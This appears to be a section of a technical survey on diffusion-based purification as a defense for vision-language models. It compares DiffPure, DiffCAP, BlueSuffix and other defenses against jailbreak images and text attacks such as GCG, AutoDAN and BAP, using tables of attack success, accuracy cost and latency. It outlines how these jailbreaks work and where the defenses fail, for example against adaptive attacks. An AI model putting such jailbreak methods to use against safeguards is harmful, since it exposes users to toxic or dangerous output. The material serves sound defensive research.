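If the toxicity rate is 35% with a clean image, 60% with the attacked image and 40% after purification, the purifier has removed 20 of the 25 percentage points that the attack added, or 80%. A share above 100% means the model was less toxic with the purified image than with the clean one.

The share is unreliable when the attack raises the rate only slightly. On LLaVA-1.5, an attack with a budget of 32/255 raised the rate by 8.3 points, so an error of 1.5 points in the purified rate would change the share by 18 points. On MiniGPT-4 at 64/255, where the attack raised the rate by 32.4 points, the same error would change the share by about 5 points.

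The formula also compares a purified image with an unpurified clean image, so any harm from purification itself counts as a remnant of the attack. As in the JPEG tests of jailbreak images, the researchers don't report rates for purified clean images.

Researchers can repeat these measurements with Perspective API only until December 31, 2026, the last day of the service according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, to compare a new purifier with these results, they will have to score the old results again with another classifier.

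### The first DiffPure test

Qi and colleagues tried DiffPure on their own jailbreak images in 2023. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and added noise with standard deviations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On that model's usual schedule, these values correspond to noise levels of about 0.06, 0.20 and 0.39. The table gives MiniGPT-4's toxicity rate in percent, with the share removed in brackets. The clean rate is 34.8%.

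| Budget | No purifier | t ≈ 0.06 | t ≈ 0.20 | t ≈ 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 (20%) | 37.5 (86%) | 48.1 (29%) |
| 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 (43%) | 32.7 (109%) | 36.1 (95%) |
| 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 (115%) | 37.1 (93%) | 39.3 (86%) |
| Unbounded | 66.0 | 33.8 (103%) | 32.8 (106%) | 31.0 (112%) |

Qi and colleagues concluded that DiffPure brings toxicity back to about the level of the clean image, which fairly describes the results at 0.20 but not the others. At 0.06, the purifier removed all of the success added by the strongest attack but only a fifth of that added by the weakest. One would expect the opposite, since a smaller perturbation takes less noise to hide.

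Chance variation in the answers can't explain this pattern, because the standard deviation between runs was at most 2.5 points. Detoxify, the second toxicity classifier, gave a similar pattern. But each budget had only one image, and the noise levels might have ranked differently with another image or another random draw of the purifier. Stable Diffusion also compresses each image before adding noise, and this compression alone may remove some of the perturbation.

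### What purification leaves behind on MiniGPT-4

Wang and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. It was trained on ImageNet and handles 256 × 256-pixel images. The attacked images and the rates without purification come from Qi and colleagues.

| Budget | No purifier | t = 0.05 | t = 0.10 | t = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 45.0 (46%) | 37.6 (85%) | 37.7 (85%) |
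| 32/255 | 59.4 | 45.5 (57%) | 43.8 (63%) | 42.3 (70%) |
| 64/255 | 67.2 | 44.5 (70%) | 42.1 (77%) | 44.1 (71%) |

At a noise level of 0.05, the purifier left a success rate of about 45% at every perturbation budget. The share removed rises from 46% to 70% only because the stronger attacks had raised the success rate more before purification, so reports should give the purified rate along with the share. More noise helped a good deal at a budget of 16/255 but little at 64/255.

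The two diffusion models also gave different results at similar noise levels. At 64/255, Stable Diffusion left a rate of 29.9% and the ImageNet model left 44.5%. A defender can't assume that a noise level chosen for one diffusion model will work as well with another.

Wang and colleagues noticed that 45% is close to the 44.1% they had measured for the clean panda photograph with added random noise of standard deviation 30/255. Purifying this noisy image at 0.05 left the rate at 44.3%. They concluded that light purification turns the perturbation into something like Gaussian noise, which MiniGPT-4 handles badly, rather than removing it completely.

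The separate toxicity scores support part of this account. The attack searches for images that elicit derogatory sentences about particular groups, so identity attacks are its most distinctive effect. The table shows the percentage of MiniGPT-4's answers with each attribute.

| Image | Any attribute | Identity attack | Profanity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 2.7 | 25.1 | 30.5 |
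| Clean with random noise | 44.1 | 3.6 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| Attacked, 64/255 | 67.2 | 15.9 | 49.6 | 63.1 |
| Attacked and purified at 0.05 | 44.5 | 2.9 | 32.2 | 38.0 |

Purification removed 98% of the identity attacks that the adversarial image added, but only 71% of the added profanity. On all four measures, the purified image has nearly the same effect as random noise. The attacker's chosen message seems to be gone, but the model still swears more because its input is degraded.

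### Does the residue really resemble noise?

To examine the residue directly, Wang and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the purified one and studied the distribution of the differences. They used two statistics. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are:

kurtosis = E[ ((X − μ) / σ)⁴ ]

Here μ is the mean of the differences and σ is their standard deviation. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. PGD changes many pixel values by nearly the full budget and none by more, so the differences have no tails and their kurtosis is much lower.

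The quantile deviation compares the sorted differences with those expected from a Gaussian distribution:

D = √( (1/N) Σᵢ (Qᵢ − Gᵢ)² )

Qᵢ is the value at rank i in the residue, and Gᵢ is the Gaussian value at the same rank. Wang and colleagues call a residue Gaussian-like if its kurtosis is between 3 and 6 and its deviation is at most 0.01, or about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table averages their figures over the three color channels and gives the last two columns on the 0 to 255 scale.

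| Budget | Image | Kurtosis | Quantile deviation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | Attacked | 1.7 | 2.6 | 10.1 |
| | Purified at 0.05 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| 32/255 | Attacked | 1.6 | 5.6 | 20.5 |
| | Purified at 0.05 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| 64/255 | Attacked | 1.8 | 9.3 | 38.9 |
| | Purified at 0.05 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 26.4 |

The distributions become much more Gaussian. For attacks of strength 64/255, the kurtosis of the residue stays just below 3, so Wang and colleagues don't count the residue as Gaussian and recommend adding more noise. At a noise level of 0.10, the kurtosis for these attacks is 3.1.

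However, neither statistic accounts for pixel position. Someone could rearrange the residue's pixels into any pattern, including one that steers the model, without changing either number. Smoothing a perturbation would also make its distribution more bell-shaped, because averages of many values tend toward a Gaussian. The statistics therefore can't distinguish random noise from a weakened version of the attack.

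The size of the residue is also a problem for the noise explanation. At 16/255 and a purifier noise level of 0.05, the residue has a standard deviation of 7.3/255 and MiniGPT-4's toxicity rate is 45.0%. Gaussian noise with about twice that standard deviation, 15/255, raised the rate only to 38.5%. Raising the purifier's noise level to 0.10 left the residue about the same size, at 7.5/255, but the rate fell to 37.6%. Something other than the amount of noise must have kept the rate high at 0.05, possibly a remnant of the attack or an artifact of the purifier, which has to shrink and enlarge images to fit its fixed resolution.

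Wang and colleagues also compared embeddings from MiniGPT-4's image encoder. They added Gaussian noise to the clean image, with the same standard deviation as the residue, and found that the purified image's embedding was closer to the noisy image's than the attacked image's was. This would also happen if purification had only brought the image closer to the clean one, so the comparison doesn't settle the question either.

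Newer models are also sensitive to random noise, though usually less so than MiniGPT-4. Noise with a standard deviation of 30/255 raised the rate by 1.0 point on Llama 3.2 Vision, 2.5 on Qwen2.5-VL and 7.6 on InternVL2.5. At 70/255, the increases were 3.1, 9.3 and 10.1 points.

### Training the model to tolerate the residue

If what remains after purification resembles noise, a defender can train the model to behave safely on noisy images. Wang and colleagues do both in DiffPure-VLM, which lightly purifies the image and passes it to a VLM fine-tuned on their dataset, Robust-VLGuard.

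The dataset contains 4,467 ordinary instructions, to keep the model useful, and 2,000 safety examples. In half of the safety examples, the image is relevant to the harmful request. In the other half, the harmful request comes with an unrelated photograph or no image. This second half matters because a jailbreak image usually has nothing to do with the request it accompanies. During training, 70% of the images receive Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.15 of the pixel range. Training adjusts the vision encoder, plus the connector in MiniGPT-4, and takes about three hours on one A100 graphics processor.

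The table compares each original model with the version trained on Robust-VLGuard, using a budget of 32/255 and purification at 0.05. It also includes models trained on VLGuard, an earlier safety dataset that supplied 1,000 of Robust-VLGuard's examples. The rates are in percent.

| Model | Training | Clean | Attacked | Purified | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | Original | 50.5 | 65.0 | 53.1 | 82% |
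| | VLGuard | 27.7 | 72.3 | 35.7 | 82% |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 29.9 | 70.6 | 33.4 | 91% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Original | 57.7 | 66.0 | 58.5 | 90% |
| | VLGuard | 50.3 | 70.4 | 51.1 | 96% |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 43.6 | 62.5 | 43.9 | 98% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Original | 34.8 | 59.4 | 45.5 | 57% |
| | VLGuard | 41.3 | 67.6 | 45.0 | 86% |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 16.0 | 53.7 | 13.6 | 106% |

Fine-tuning alone doesn't stop the attack. Without a purifier, InternVL2's rate under attack was higher after training on Robust-VLGuard than before. The full defense then lowered it from 70.6% to 33.4%, close to the 29.9% rate on clean images.

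On InternVL2, the final rate is lower almost entirely because training made the model less toxic in general. Training lowered the clean rate by 20.6 points and the purified rate by 19.7. The purified rate was 2.6 points above the clean rate before training and 3.5 points above it afterward, so the model didn't become better at ignoring the residue. MiniGPT-4 did become better at this. Its purified rate went from 10.7 points above the clean rate before training to 2.4 points below it afterward, and random noise no longer affected the model much.

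A noise level of 0.05 was too low for the strongest attack (64/255). It removed 60% of the added attack success on the fine-tuned InternVL2 and 68% on the fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, while a level of 0.10 removed 79% and 112%, respectively. Wang and colleagues recommend 0.10 as a good compromise between time and robustness, although it still left the attack success rate on InternVL2 5.8 points above its clean rate.

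They also compared DiffPure with JailGuard, a detector that makes several altered copies of an input by masking, flipping, blurring or resizing the image. It runs the VLM on every copy and treats large differences between the answers as a sign of attack. On LLaVA-1.5 trained on VLGuard, JailGuard lowered the rate from 70.4% to 52.1% and DiffPure lowered it to 51.1%. On the version trained on Robust-VLGuard, JailGuard reached 48.9% and DiffPure 43.9%, removing 72% and 98% of the added success, respectively. DiffPure's advantage thus appears mainly with a model that has learned to tolerate noise.

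Safety training can make a model refuse ordinary tasks or fail at them, so Wang and colleagues tested the models on MM-Vet. This benchmark covers recognition, reading, knowledge, writing, spatial reasoning and mathematics. GPT-4 grades the answers, and scores are out of 100.

| Model | Original, clean | Original, noisy | VLGuard, clean | Robust-VLGuard, clean | Robust-VLGuard, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
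| InternVL2 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 42.9 | 56.2 | 52.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.0 | 31.3 | 28.8 | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.7 | 24.0 | 17.5 | 26.9 | 27.3 |

Training on Robust-VLGuard lowered InternVL2's score on clean images by 3.7 points, whereas training on VLGuard lowered it by 17.0. Much of VLGuard's low toxicity rate on this model therefore came from making the model less useful. MiniGPT-4's score did not fall on clean images and rose by 3.3 points on noisy ones. These scores measure the effect of the training alone, because the test images did not go through the purifier.

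In all these experiments, the attacker didn't compute the perturbation through the purifier, so the results apply to a grey-box attacker. Even JPEG compression can remove much of a jailbreak made by such an attacker. Qi and colleagues warn that DiffPure might fail against adaptive attacks.

### Counting harmful answers to 40 requests

RealToxicityPrompts measures offensive language, not compliance with harmful requests. Fu and colleagues ran a small test of compliance for DiffCAP, the purifier that chooses its noise level for each image. They gave 40 harmful requests to MiniGPT-4 with a jailbreak image made by Qi and colleagues' method at 16/255, and counted the answers that violated safety policy.

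| Type of request | Clean image | Attacked | Attacked and purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an identity group (11) | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Disinformation (13) | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Violence or crime (13) | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Hostility to humanity (3) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reported total (40) | 16 | 24 | 14 |

DiffCAP removed 125% of the added success, based on the reported totals. The attacked categories add up to 27, not the reported 24, which would lower the share to 118%. Either way, the purifier brought the model back to roughly its ordinary behavior. The difference between 14 successes on purified images and 16 on clean ones is too small to show that purified images are safer, since chance could easily shift a count out of 40 by three. Fu and colleagues present the result as promising and leave a proper jailbreak benchmark to later work.

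### When the attacker also changes the prompt

An image purifier leaves legible harmful text in a picture intact and has no effect on a jailbreak in the text prompt. An attacker can combine a perturbed image with a manipulated prompt, in which case purification addresses only the image part of the attack.

In *BlueSuffix*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested DiffPure alone against image attacks, text attacks and attacks that combine the two. The image attacks are the standard jailbreak image and ImgJP, which optimizes an image so that the model begins its answer by agreeing. The text attacks are GCG, which appends an optimized string to the request, and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts by repeatedly selecting and varying them. The combined attack, BAP, pairs an image perturbation that works with any request with a prompt that ChatGPT has strengthened. The table shows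 attack success in percent before and after DiffPure.

| Attack | Altered input | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreak image | Image | 57.5 → 42.5 | 47.5 → 40.0 | 42.5 → 37.5 |
| ImgJP | Image | 75.0 → 45.0 | 66.0 → 41.0 | 45.0 → 32.0 |
| GCG | Prompt | 60.0 → 59.0 | 46.0 → 44.0 | 58.0 → 58.0 |
| AutoDAN | Prompt | 80.0 → 80.0 | 59.0 → 58.0 | 60.0 → 61.0 |
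| BAP | Both | 61.0 → 32.5 | 62.3 → 22.8 | 58.5 → 25.3 |

As expected, DiffPure made almost no difference to the text attacks. Its results against the image attacks look weak, but the comparison doesn't include harmful-answer rates for the same requests with clean images, so we can't tell what share of the attacks' effect it removed. The model would probably have given some of the remaining harmful answers even with a clean image. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model with stronger safety training, DiffPure alone lowered BAP's success rate from about 41% to between 1.4% and 2.7%.

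These rates aren't comparable with those from RealToxicityPrompts because GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful. GPT-4o judged 61% of LLaVA-1.5's answers under BAP harmful, but their average Perspective score was 0.20, so at most 40% of them could have scored above 0.5. A toxicity score can miss the most dangerous answers because clear instructions for committing a crime need not contain any offensive words.

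BlueSuffix adds two text defenses to the diffusion purifier:

1. A language model, either GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B, rewrites the user's prompt while keeping its meaning. In a published example, the rewritten prompt also points out that the request may be malicious.
2. A fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small language model, writes a short suffix that goes after the rewritten prompt.

Zhao and colleagues train the suffix generator π by reinforcement learning, with the objective

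maximize E[ R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

The reward R(y) is 1 if the judge classifies the VLM's answer y as harmless and 0 if not. The KL term keeps the generator close to the original GPT-2, π_ref, and β sets the weight of this term. Zhao and colleagues train the generator using BAP attacks on LLaVA-1.5, but apply the same generator to the other models.

To see what each part contributes, they tested the parts separately and together against BAP. The figures are success rates in percent.

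| Defense | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| Image purifier | 32.5 | 22.8 |
| Text rewriting | 22.4 | 18.2 |
| Suffix | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Image purifier and text rewriting | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| Image purifier and suffix | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| Text rewriting and suffix | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| All three | 4.7 | 9.4 |

The image purifier is the weakest of the three defenses on its own, but adding it to the two text defenses cuts the number of jailbreaks that still succeed by 70% on LLaVA-1.5 and by a third on MiniGPT-4. Rewriting the text prompt sometimes produces a stronger jailbreak than the original.

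Zhao and colleagues argue that the suffix works by using information from both the image and the text. They cite a rise in the estimated mutual information between the model's inputs and its output, from 4.37 to 4.47, when they included the suffix. Adding an input can never lower mutual information, so a small increase is weak evidence. The generator also receives only the text when it writes a suffix, so it can't tailor the suffix to a particular image.

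Readers can calculate the share removed for another dataset, RedTeam-2K, because Zhao and colleagues also report how often its requests succeed with clean images and unaltered prompts.

| Model | No attack | BAP | BAP with BlueSuffix | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.8 | 80.2 | 7.1 | 158% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 29.2 | 82.2 | 14.9 | 127% |
| InstructBLIP | 30.1 | 77.1 | 9.6 | 144% |

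The shares are far above 100% because the text defenses also make the models refuse harmful requests that come without an attack. On LLaVA-1.5, BlueSuffix lowered the success of such requests from 33.8% to 8.0%. This protection is useful, but it isn't purification and shouldn't be counted as an effect of an image purifier.

The defenses appear to make ordinary conversations only slightly worse. On 500 harmless prompts, LLaVA-1.5 gave a suitable answer 81.6% of the time without a defense, 78.8% with DiffPure and 78.0% with BlueSuffix. The prompts come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for text-only models, so this test would hardly detect any loss of image detail caused by purification.

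Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about BlueSuffix, runs BAP again on images and prompts that the defense has already processed, and then submits the results. The attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%. But this attack doesn't optimize the perturbation through the purifier, so it is much weaker than an adaptive attack with BPDA and EOT. CoDefend, from Zhu and colleagues, also pairs a diffusion purifier with a change to the prompt. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), no published adaptive attack has broken CoDefend, though this may only mean that nobody has seriously tried.

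## Measuring the cost in ordinary accuracy and time

A purifier has to alter every image because it can't detect in advance which ones an attacker has perturbed. It therefore delays results for all users and lowers the model's accuracy on unattacked images, but it helps only the users whose images have been perturbed.

### When the benefit outweighs the clean cost

Let C be the clean cost, G the accuracy that the purifier restores on attacked images and p the share of images that attackers have altered. The purifier then changes the model's overall accuracy by

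p · G − (1 − p) · C

Suppose a purifier lowers accuracy on clean images by 5 points and raises accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 60%. If a service handles 100,000 images and 1 in 1,000 is attacked, the purifier gains 60 correct answers and loses about 5,000. It raises overall accuracy only if the share of attacked images is above C / (C + G), where C is the accuracy lost on clean images and G is the accuracy gained on attacked ones. In this example, that threshold is 7.7%.

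The purifier may still be worth running, since an answer that an attacker controls can do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. In this example, purifying is worthwhile only if each rescued answer is worth at least 83 ordinary ones. An operator can improve the trade-off by purifying only images from strangers, such as sellers' product photos, where p is likely to be higher.

### Clean and attacked accuracy in DiffCAP's tests

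Fu and colleagues compared defenses on two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) and OpenFlamingo (9 billion). They included their own purifier, DiffCAP, which adds noise to an image until its embedding stabilizes. They drew 500 images at random for each dataset. TextVQA has questions about words in photographs, and VQAv2 has general questions about photographs.

The attack was grey-box and used 100 updates of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically. A second round, run at higher numerical precision, targeted the images on which the first had too little effect. The table gives accuracy in percent.

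| Model | Purifier | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 2/255 | TextVQA, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| | JPEG-DL | 34.6 | 27.2 | 21.1 | 68.8 | 60.8 | 45.8 |
| | DiffPure | 20.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 67.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| | CLIPure | 36.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 73.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| | DiffCAP | 28.3 | 29.0 | 28.9 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 68.5 |
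| OpenFlamingo | None | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| | JPEG-DL | 23.4 | 15.9 | 13.1 | 46.8 | 39.5 | 32.4 |
| | DiffPure | 13.6 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 45.1 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| | CLIPure | 20.5 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 47.3 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| | DiffCAP | 18.6 | 16.2 | 16.7 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 45.3 |

With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so small differences may be due to chance. The drops on TextVQA are much larger than that. With DiffPure, LLaVA-1.5 gave 44% fewer correct answers to questions about text but only 10% fewer to general questions. With DiffCAP, the drops were 24% and 6%. OpenFlamingo shows the same pattern.

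With either diffusion purifier, accuracy is nearly the same on attacked and clean images, so the remaining loss comes mainly from the purification itself. JPEG-DL, by contrast, did little harm to accuracy on clean TextVQA images, but a 4/255 attack still reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 34.6% to 21.1%.

At that budget, DiffPure improves LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy on TextVQA only if more than 42% of images are attacked. The threshold is 23% for DiffCAP and 11% for JPEG-DL. On VQAv2, it is between 6% and 11% for all three methods. Compression may therefore be the better choice for a service that mostly reads documents, unless the service expects strong attacks.

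The loss in accuracy on questions about text in images can be much larger than the average loss. Fu and colleagues report that, in a separate test on 100 images per dataset, DiffCAP lowered clean performance by only 3.3 points on average, a figure that combines captioning scores with accuracy across both models. On TextVQA alone, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 36.9% to 25.1%.

They also tested FARE, a method that trains the vision encoder to withstand perturbations. The version trained at 4/255 lowered LLaVA-1.5's clean TextVQA accuracy to 27.6%, slightly below DiffCAP's, and scored 10.9% under a 4/255 attack. But this comparison favors the purifiers, because the attacker knew the model, including its robust encoder, but not the purifier.

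### Why reading suffers most

A dog in a photograph can be recognized by its outline, fur, ears or surroundings, and noise rarely hides all of them. But identifying a printed digit may depend on a single thin stroke. If noise covers the stroke that separates an 8 from a 3, both digits are plausible reconstructions, and the diffusion model has no way to recover the right one.

Small errors also add up over the length of a word or number. If each character independently has a 95% chance of surviving purification, a ten-character serial number survives intact about 60% of the time. A caption, by contrast, can remain correct even if several small details change.

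JPEG does better here because letters usually contrast strongly with their background, so their strokes produce large coefficients that survive rounding more easily than the small ones from a faint perturbation. This may explain why JPEG-DL lost about the same share of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers on TextVQA as on VQAv2.

Resizing can reduce accuracy more than the noise does. Lin and colleagues found that shrinking TextVQA photographs to the diffusion model's fixed resolution raised one purifier's accuracy loss on clean images from 4.0 to 35.7 points. They also found that purifying only the parts of the image containing text reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the whole image.

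### Captioning, and why CLIPure failed at it

Fu and colleagues ran the same comparison on image captioning, using two collections of photographs, COCO and Flickr30k. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which can exceed 100.

| Model | Purifier | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | Flickr30k, clean | Flickr30k, 2/255 | Flickr30k, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 77.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
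| | JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 106.4 | 77.2 | 74.8 | 69.6 | 47.9 |
| | DiffPure | 106.5 | 108.4 | 105.0 | 65.5 | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| | CLIPure | 115.1 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 76.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| | DiffCAP | 120.4 | 119.6 | 116.9 | 75.0 | 72.7 | 72.1 |
| OpenFlamingo | None | 79.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 60.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| | JPEG-DL | 78.2 | 66.1 | 43.9 | 58.8 | 47.6 | 30.7 |
| | DiffPure | 74.9 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
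| | CLIPure | 80.8 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 59.3 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| | DiffCAP | 81.4 | 79.3 | 78.4 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 57.2 |

DiffCAP's apparent improvement to LLaVA-1.5's captions of clean COCO images is probably due to chance. In the 100-image test, the score fell from 125.9 to 122.2. JPEG-DL again quickly becomes less effective as the attack gets stronger. At an attack budget of 16/255, LLaVA-1.5 scored 5.0 on COCO with JPEG-DL, 100.0 with DiffPure and 109.7 with DiffCAP.

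CLIPure barely changed LLaVA-1.5's captions for clean images, but it gave almost no protection against attacks. It corrects only CLIP's summary vector for the whole image, while LLaVA-1.5 writes its captions from the patch vectors, which still carry the attack. CLIPure works well when CLIP itself classifies images, because CLIP then uses the summary vector. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and other renditions of objects, accuracy with CLIPure was 84.6% under a 4/255 attack, compared with 87.9% for clean images without a purifier. When a purifier barely affects results on clean images, the reason may be that it doesn't change the information the model uses.

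Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on captions of clean images with a different score, which uses CLIP to measure similarity of meaning. DiffPure in its ImageNet configuration lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 95.1 to 79.5, while their own purifier, CoDefend, lowered it to 91.0.

They also recorded cases where purification lowered accuracy further instead of restoring it. BLIP, an early VLM, answered 61.8% of questions correctly under an attack called BSA, but only 50.4% after DiffPure had purified the same images. Under another attack, VLAttack, purification lowered accuracy from 50.4% to 44.5%. Both attacks were weak and left many answers correct, so the purifier had little damage to repair and could spoil many correct answers. The percentages imply samples of only 131 and 119 questions, and the drop under VLAttack amounts to seven answers.

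### Lost detail and invented content

A purified image can be further from the original than the attacked one was. Fu and colleagues measured this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

For COCO images attacked at 4/255 on OpenFlamingo, PSNR was 24.3 after DiffPure and 29.0 after DiffCAP. These values correspond to root-mean-square errors (RMSE) of about 16 and 9 between the purified and clean images on the 0 to 255 scale, although the attack changed no pixel value by more than 4. Purification replaces the attacker's small, targeted error with a larger, untargeted one, which is usually worthwhile for recognizing objects but not for reading text.

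Some of these errors change what the picture shows. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) gives examples of unguided denoising removing an airplane's wing, smoothing away a cat's ears and destroying the texture of a dog's coat. To prevent this, the paper's method steers each denoising step toward images that the classifier labels with confidence, which takes extra time.

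When the diffusion model adds false detail, it can mislead more than blur does, because a blurred price is visibly unreadable but nothing shows the VLM that a sharp, wrong digit is a guess.

The loss was smaller on faces, where Nie and colleagues tested whether a classifier could still tell if a person wore glasses. After purification with DiffPure at t = 0.4, the classifier was 93.9% accurate on clean photographs. It was 99.4% accurate with another purifier, which offered no protection under attack, so DiffPure probably lowered clean accuracy by at least five points. The test doesn't measure whether a purified face still looks like the same person, which would matter to anyone using a VLM to compare photographs.

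### Images unlike the training data

Zhang and colleagues, who studied the attack that hides instructions in images, warn that DiffPure assumes its inputs resemble the diffusion model's training data. Purifying other kinds of images would require retraining the model, which may not be feasible.

Evidence on whether purification lowers accuracy on clean images is mixed. In Fu and colleagues' classification tests, which used 1,000 images per dataset, DiffPure did not lower accuracy on Caltech-101, a collection of ordinary object pictures, but lowered it by 6.9 points on ImageNet-R. DiffCAP, which adds less noise, lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on both, so adding less noise seems to reduce the loss.

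CLIP's accuracy was 75.5% on clean photographs and 58.5% on clean black-and-white sketches. After a 4/255 attack and purification at DiffCAP's usual threshold, both figures were about a tenth lower, so the drop was no worse for sketches than for photographs. On handwritten digits, accuracy after an attack and purification was 79.6%, higher than the 75.2% on clean digits without purification.

Sketches and single digits are large, simple shapes, so good results on them don't show that a purifier trained on photographs can handle an invoice, a medical scan or a chart with thin lines.

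VLMs also scored slightly higher with DiffCAP than with no purifier on POPE, which tests whether a VLM reports objects that aren't in a picture. The model answers yes-or-no questions about objects chosen at random, common objects, and objects that often appear alongside the picture's real contents. The scores are F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of real objects that the model finds.

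| Object asked about | Clean image | After DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Common | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Often seen with the real contents | 82.7 | 83.2 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that DiffCAP suppresses misleading high-frequency signals. The gains are small and reported without error ranges, so they are better evidence that light purification doesn't worsen object hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 than that it reduces it. POPE tests for whole objects and would not detect an altered letter or a missing button.

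### A rule for estimating time

Most of a diffusion purifier's running time goes to its denoising network. The time is roughly

time ≈ denoiser evaluations × image tiles × draws × time per evaluation

An evaluation is one run of the network. If an image is larger than the network accepts, the purifier cuts it into tiles. For example, a 960 × 540 screenshot needs 15 tiles of 256 × 256 pixels if the tiles overlap by 32 pixels. With four evaluations per tile and one draw, the network runs 60 times.

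Lin and colleagues' measurements on such pages fit the rule well. On an H100 graphics processor, one draw took 0.57 seconds with two evaluations per tile, 1.05 seconds with four and 45.57 seconds with 200. Each evaluation of the full set of tiles therefore took about 0.23 seconds, plus a small fixed overhead. SSNI took 12.35 seconds even though it denoised in only two steps, because it also runs the network to estimate how much noise to add.

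Extra draws can recover some of the accuracy that purification loses on clean images. With the four-evaluation purifier, combining 20 draws by vote reduced the loss on TextVQA from about 11 points to 4. But one draw took 1.41 seconds on these photographs, so 20 take about 28 seconds of computation, and the VLM has to answer the question 20 times. A defender with several processors can run tiles and draws in parallel, but the denoising steps have to run in sequence because each one starts from the result of the previous one.

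### Measured times and the wait for an answer

Fu and colleagues measured about 1.1 seconds per image for DiffCAP and 2.3 for DiffPure on an A100 graphics processor. DiffCAP used about a third as many denoising steps but took about half the time, so part of the work doesn't shrink with the number of steps. Each round of its search for a noise level took about 10 milliseconds, and the one-time calibration of the threshold took 3.4 seconds.

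One way to save time is to train the network to denoise in a single evaluation. Lei, Yam and colleagues do this in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024), using a model that works on compressed images. They train it to give consistent results from different noise levels and to remove perturbations along with the noise. Because denoising in one large step can produce an image that differs from the original, they also give the model a map of the edges in the input image. Their purifier takes about 0.1 seconds per image.

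A purifier without a diffusion model isn't always faster than one with it, but *ZeroPur* (2024) describes one that handles about two ImageNet pictures per second. The same paper cites 156 seconds per picture for MimicDiffusion, a slow diffusion purifier.

| Purifier | Seconds per image | Processor | Peak graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG-DL | 0.01 | CPU | None |
| CLIPure | 0.01 | A100 | 0.3 GB |
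| Lei and colleagues | 0.1 | Not stated | Not stated |
| ZeroPur | 0.5 | RTX A6000 | Not stated |
| DiffCAP | 1.1 | A100 | 2.5 GB |
| DiffPure | 2.3 | A100 | 2.7 GB |
| MimicDiffusion | 156 | RTX 4090 | Not stated |

Fu and colleagues call their comparison end-to-end, but it leaves out the time the VLM takes to answer. That time can be roughly estimated for LLaVA-1.5, whose 7 billion parameters fill about 14 GB at 16 bits each. The processor has to read all of them to generate each token. An A100 with 40 GB of memory can read about 1,550 GB per second, so each token takes at least 9 milliseconds. A 100-token description takes about a second, and a one-word answer takes perhaps a tenth of a second, mostly to process the image and the question.

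By this estimate, DiffCAP roughly doubles the wait for a description and makes a one-word answer take about ten times as long. The one-step purifier would double the wait for a one-word answer, and JPEG would add a delay too short to notice.

The added computation also costs money. If each GPU processes one image at a time, a service that receives a million images a day would need about 13 A100s running continuously for DiffCAP or 27 for DiffPure, though batching could reduce this. JPEG compression would need a fraction of one CPU. The service can purify a picture once and reuse the result for every question about it, but an agent that browses the web has to purify a new screenshot at almost every step.

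## Attacks through the diffusion purifier on image classifiers

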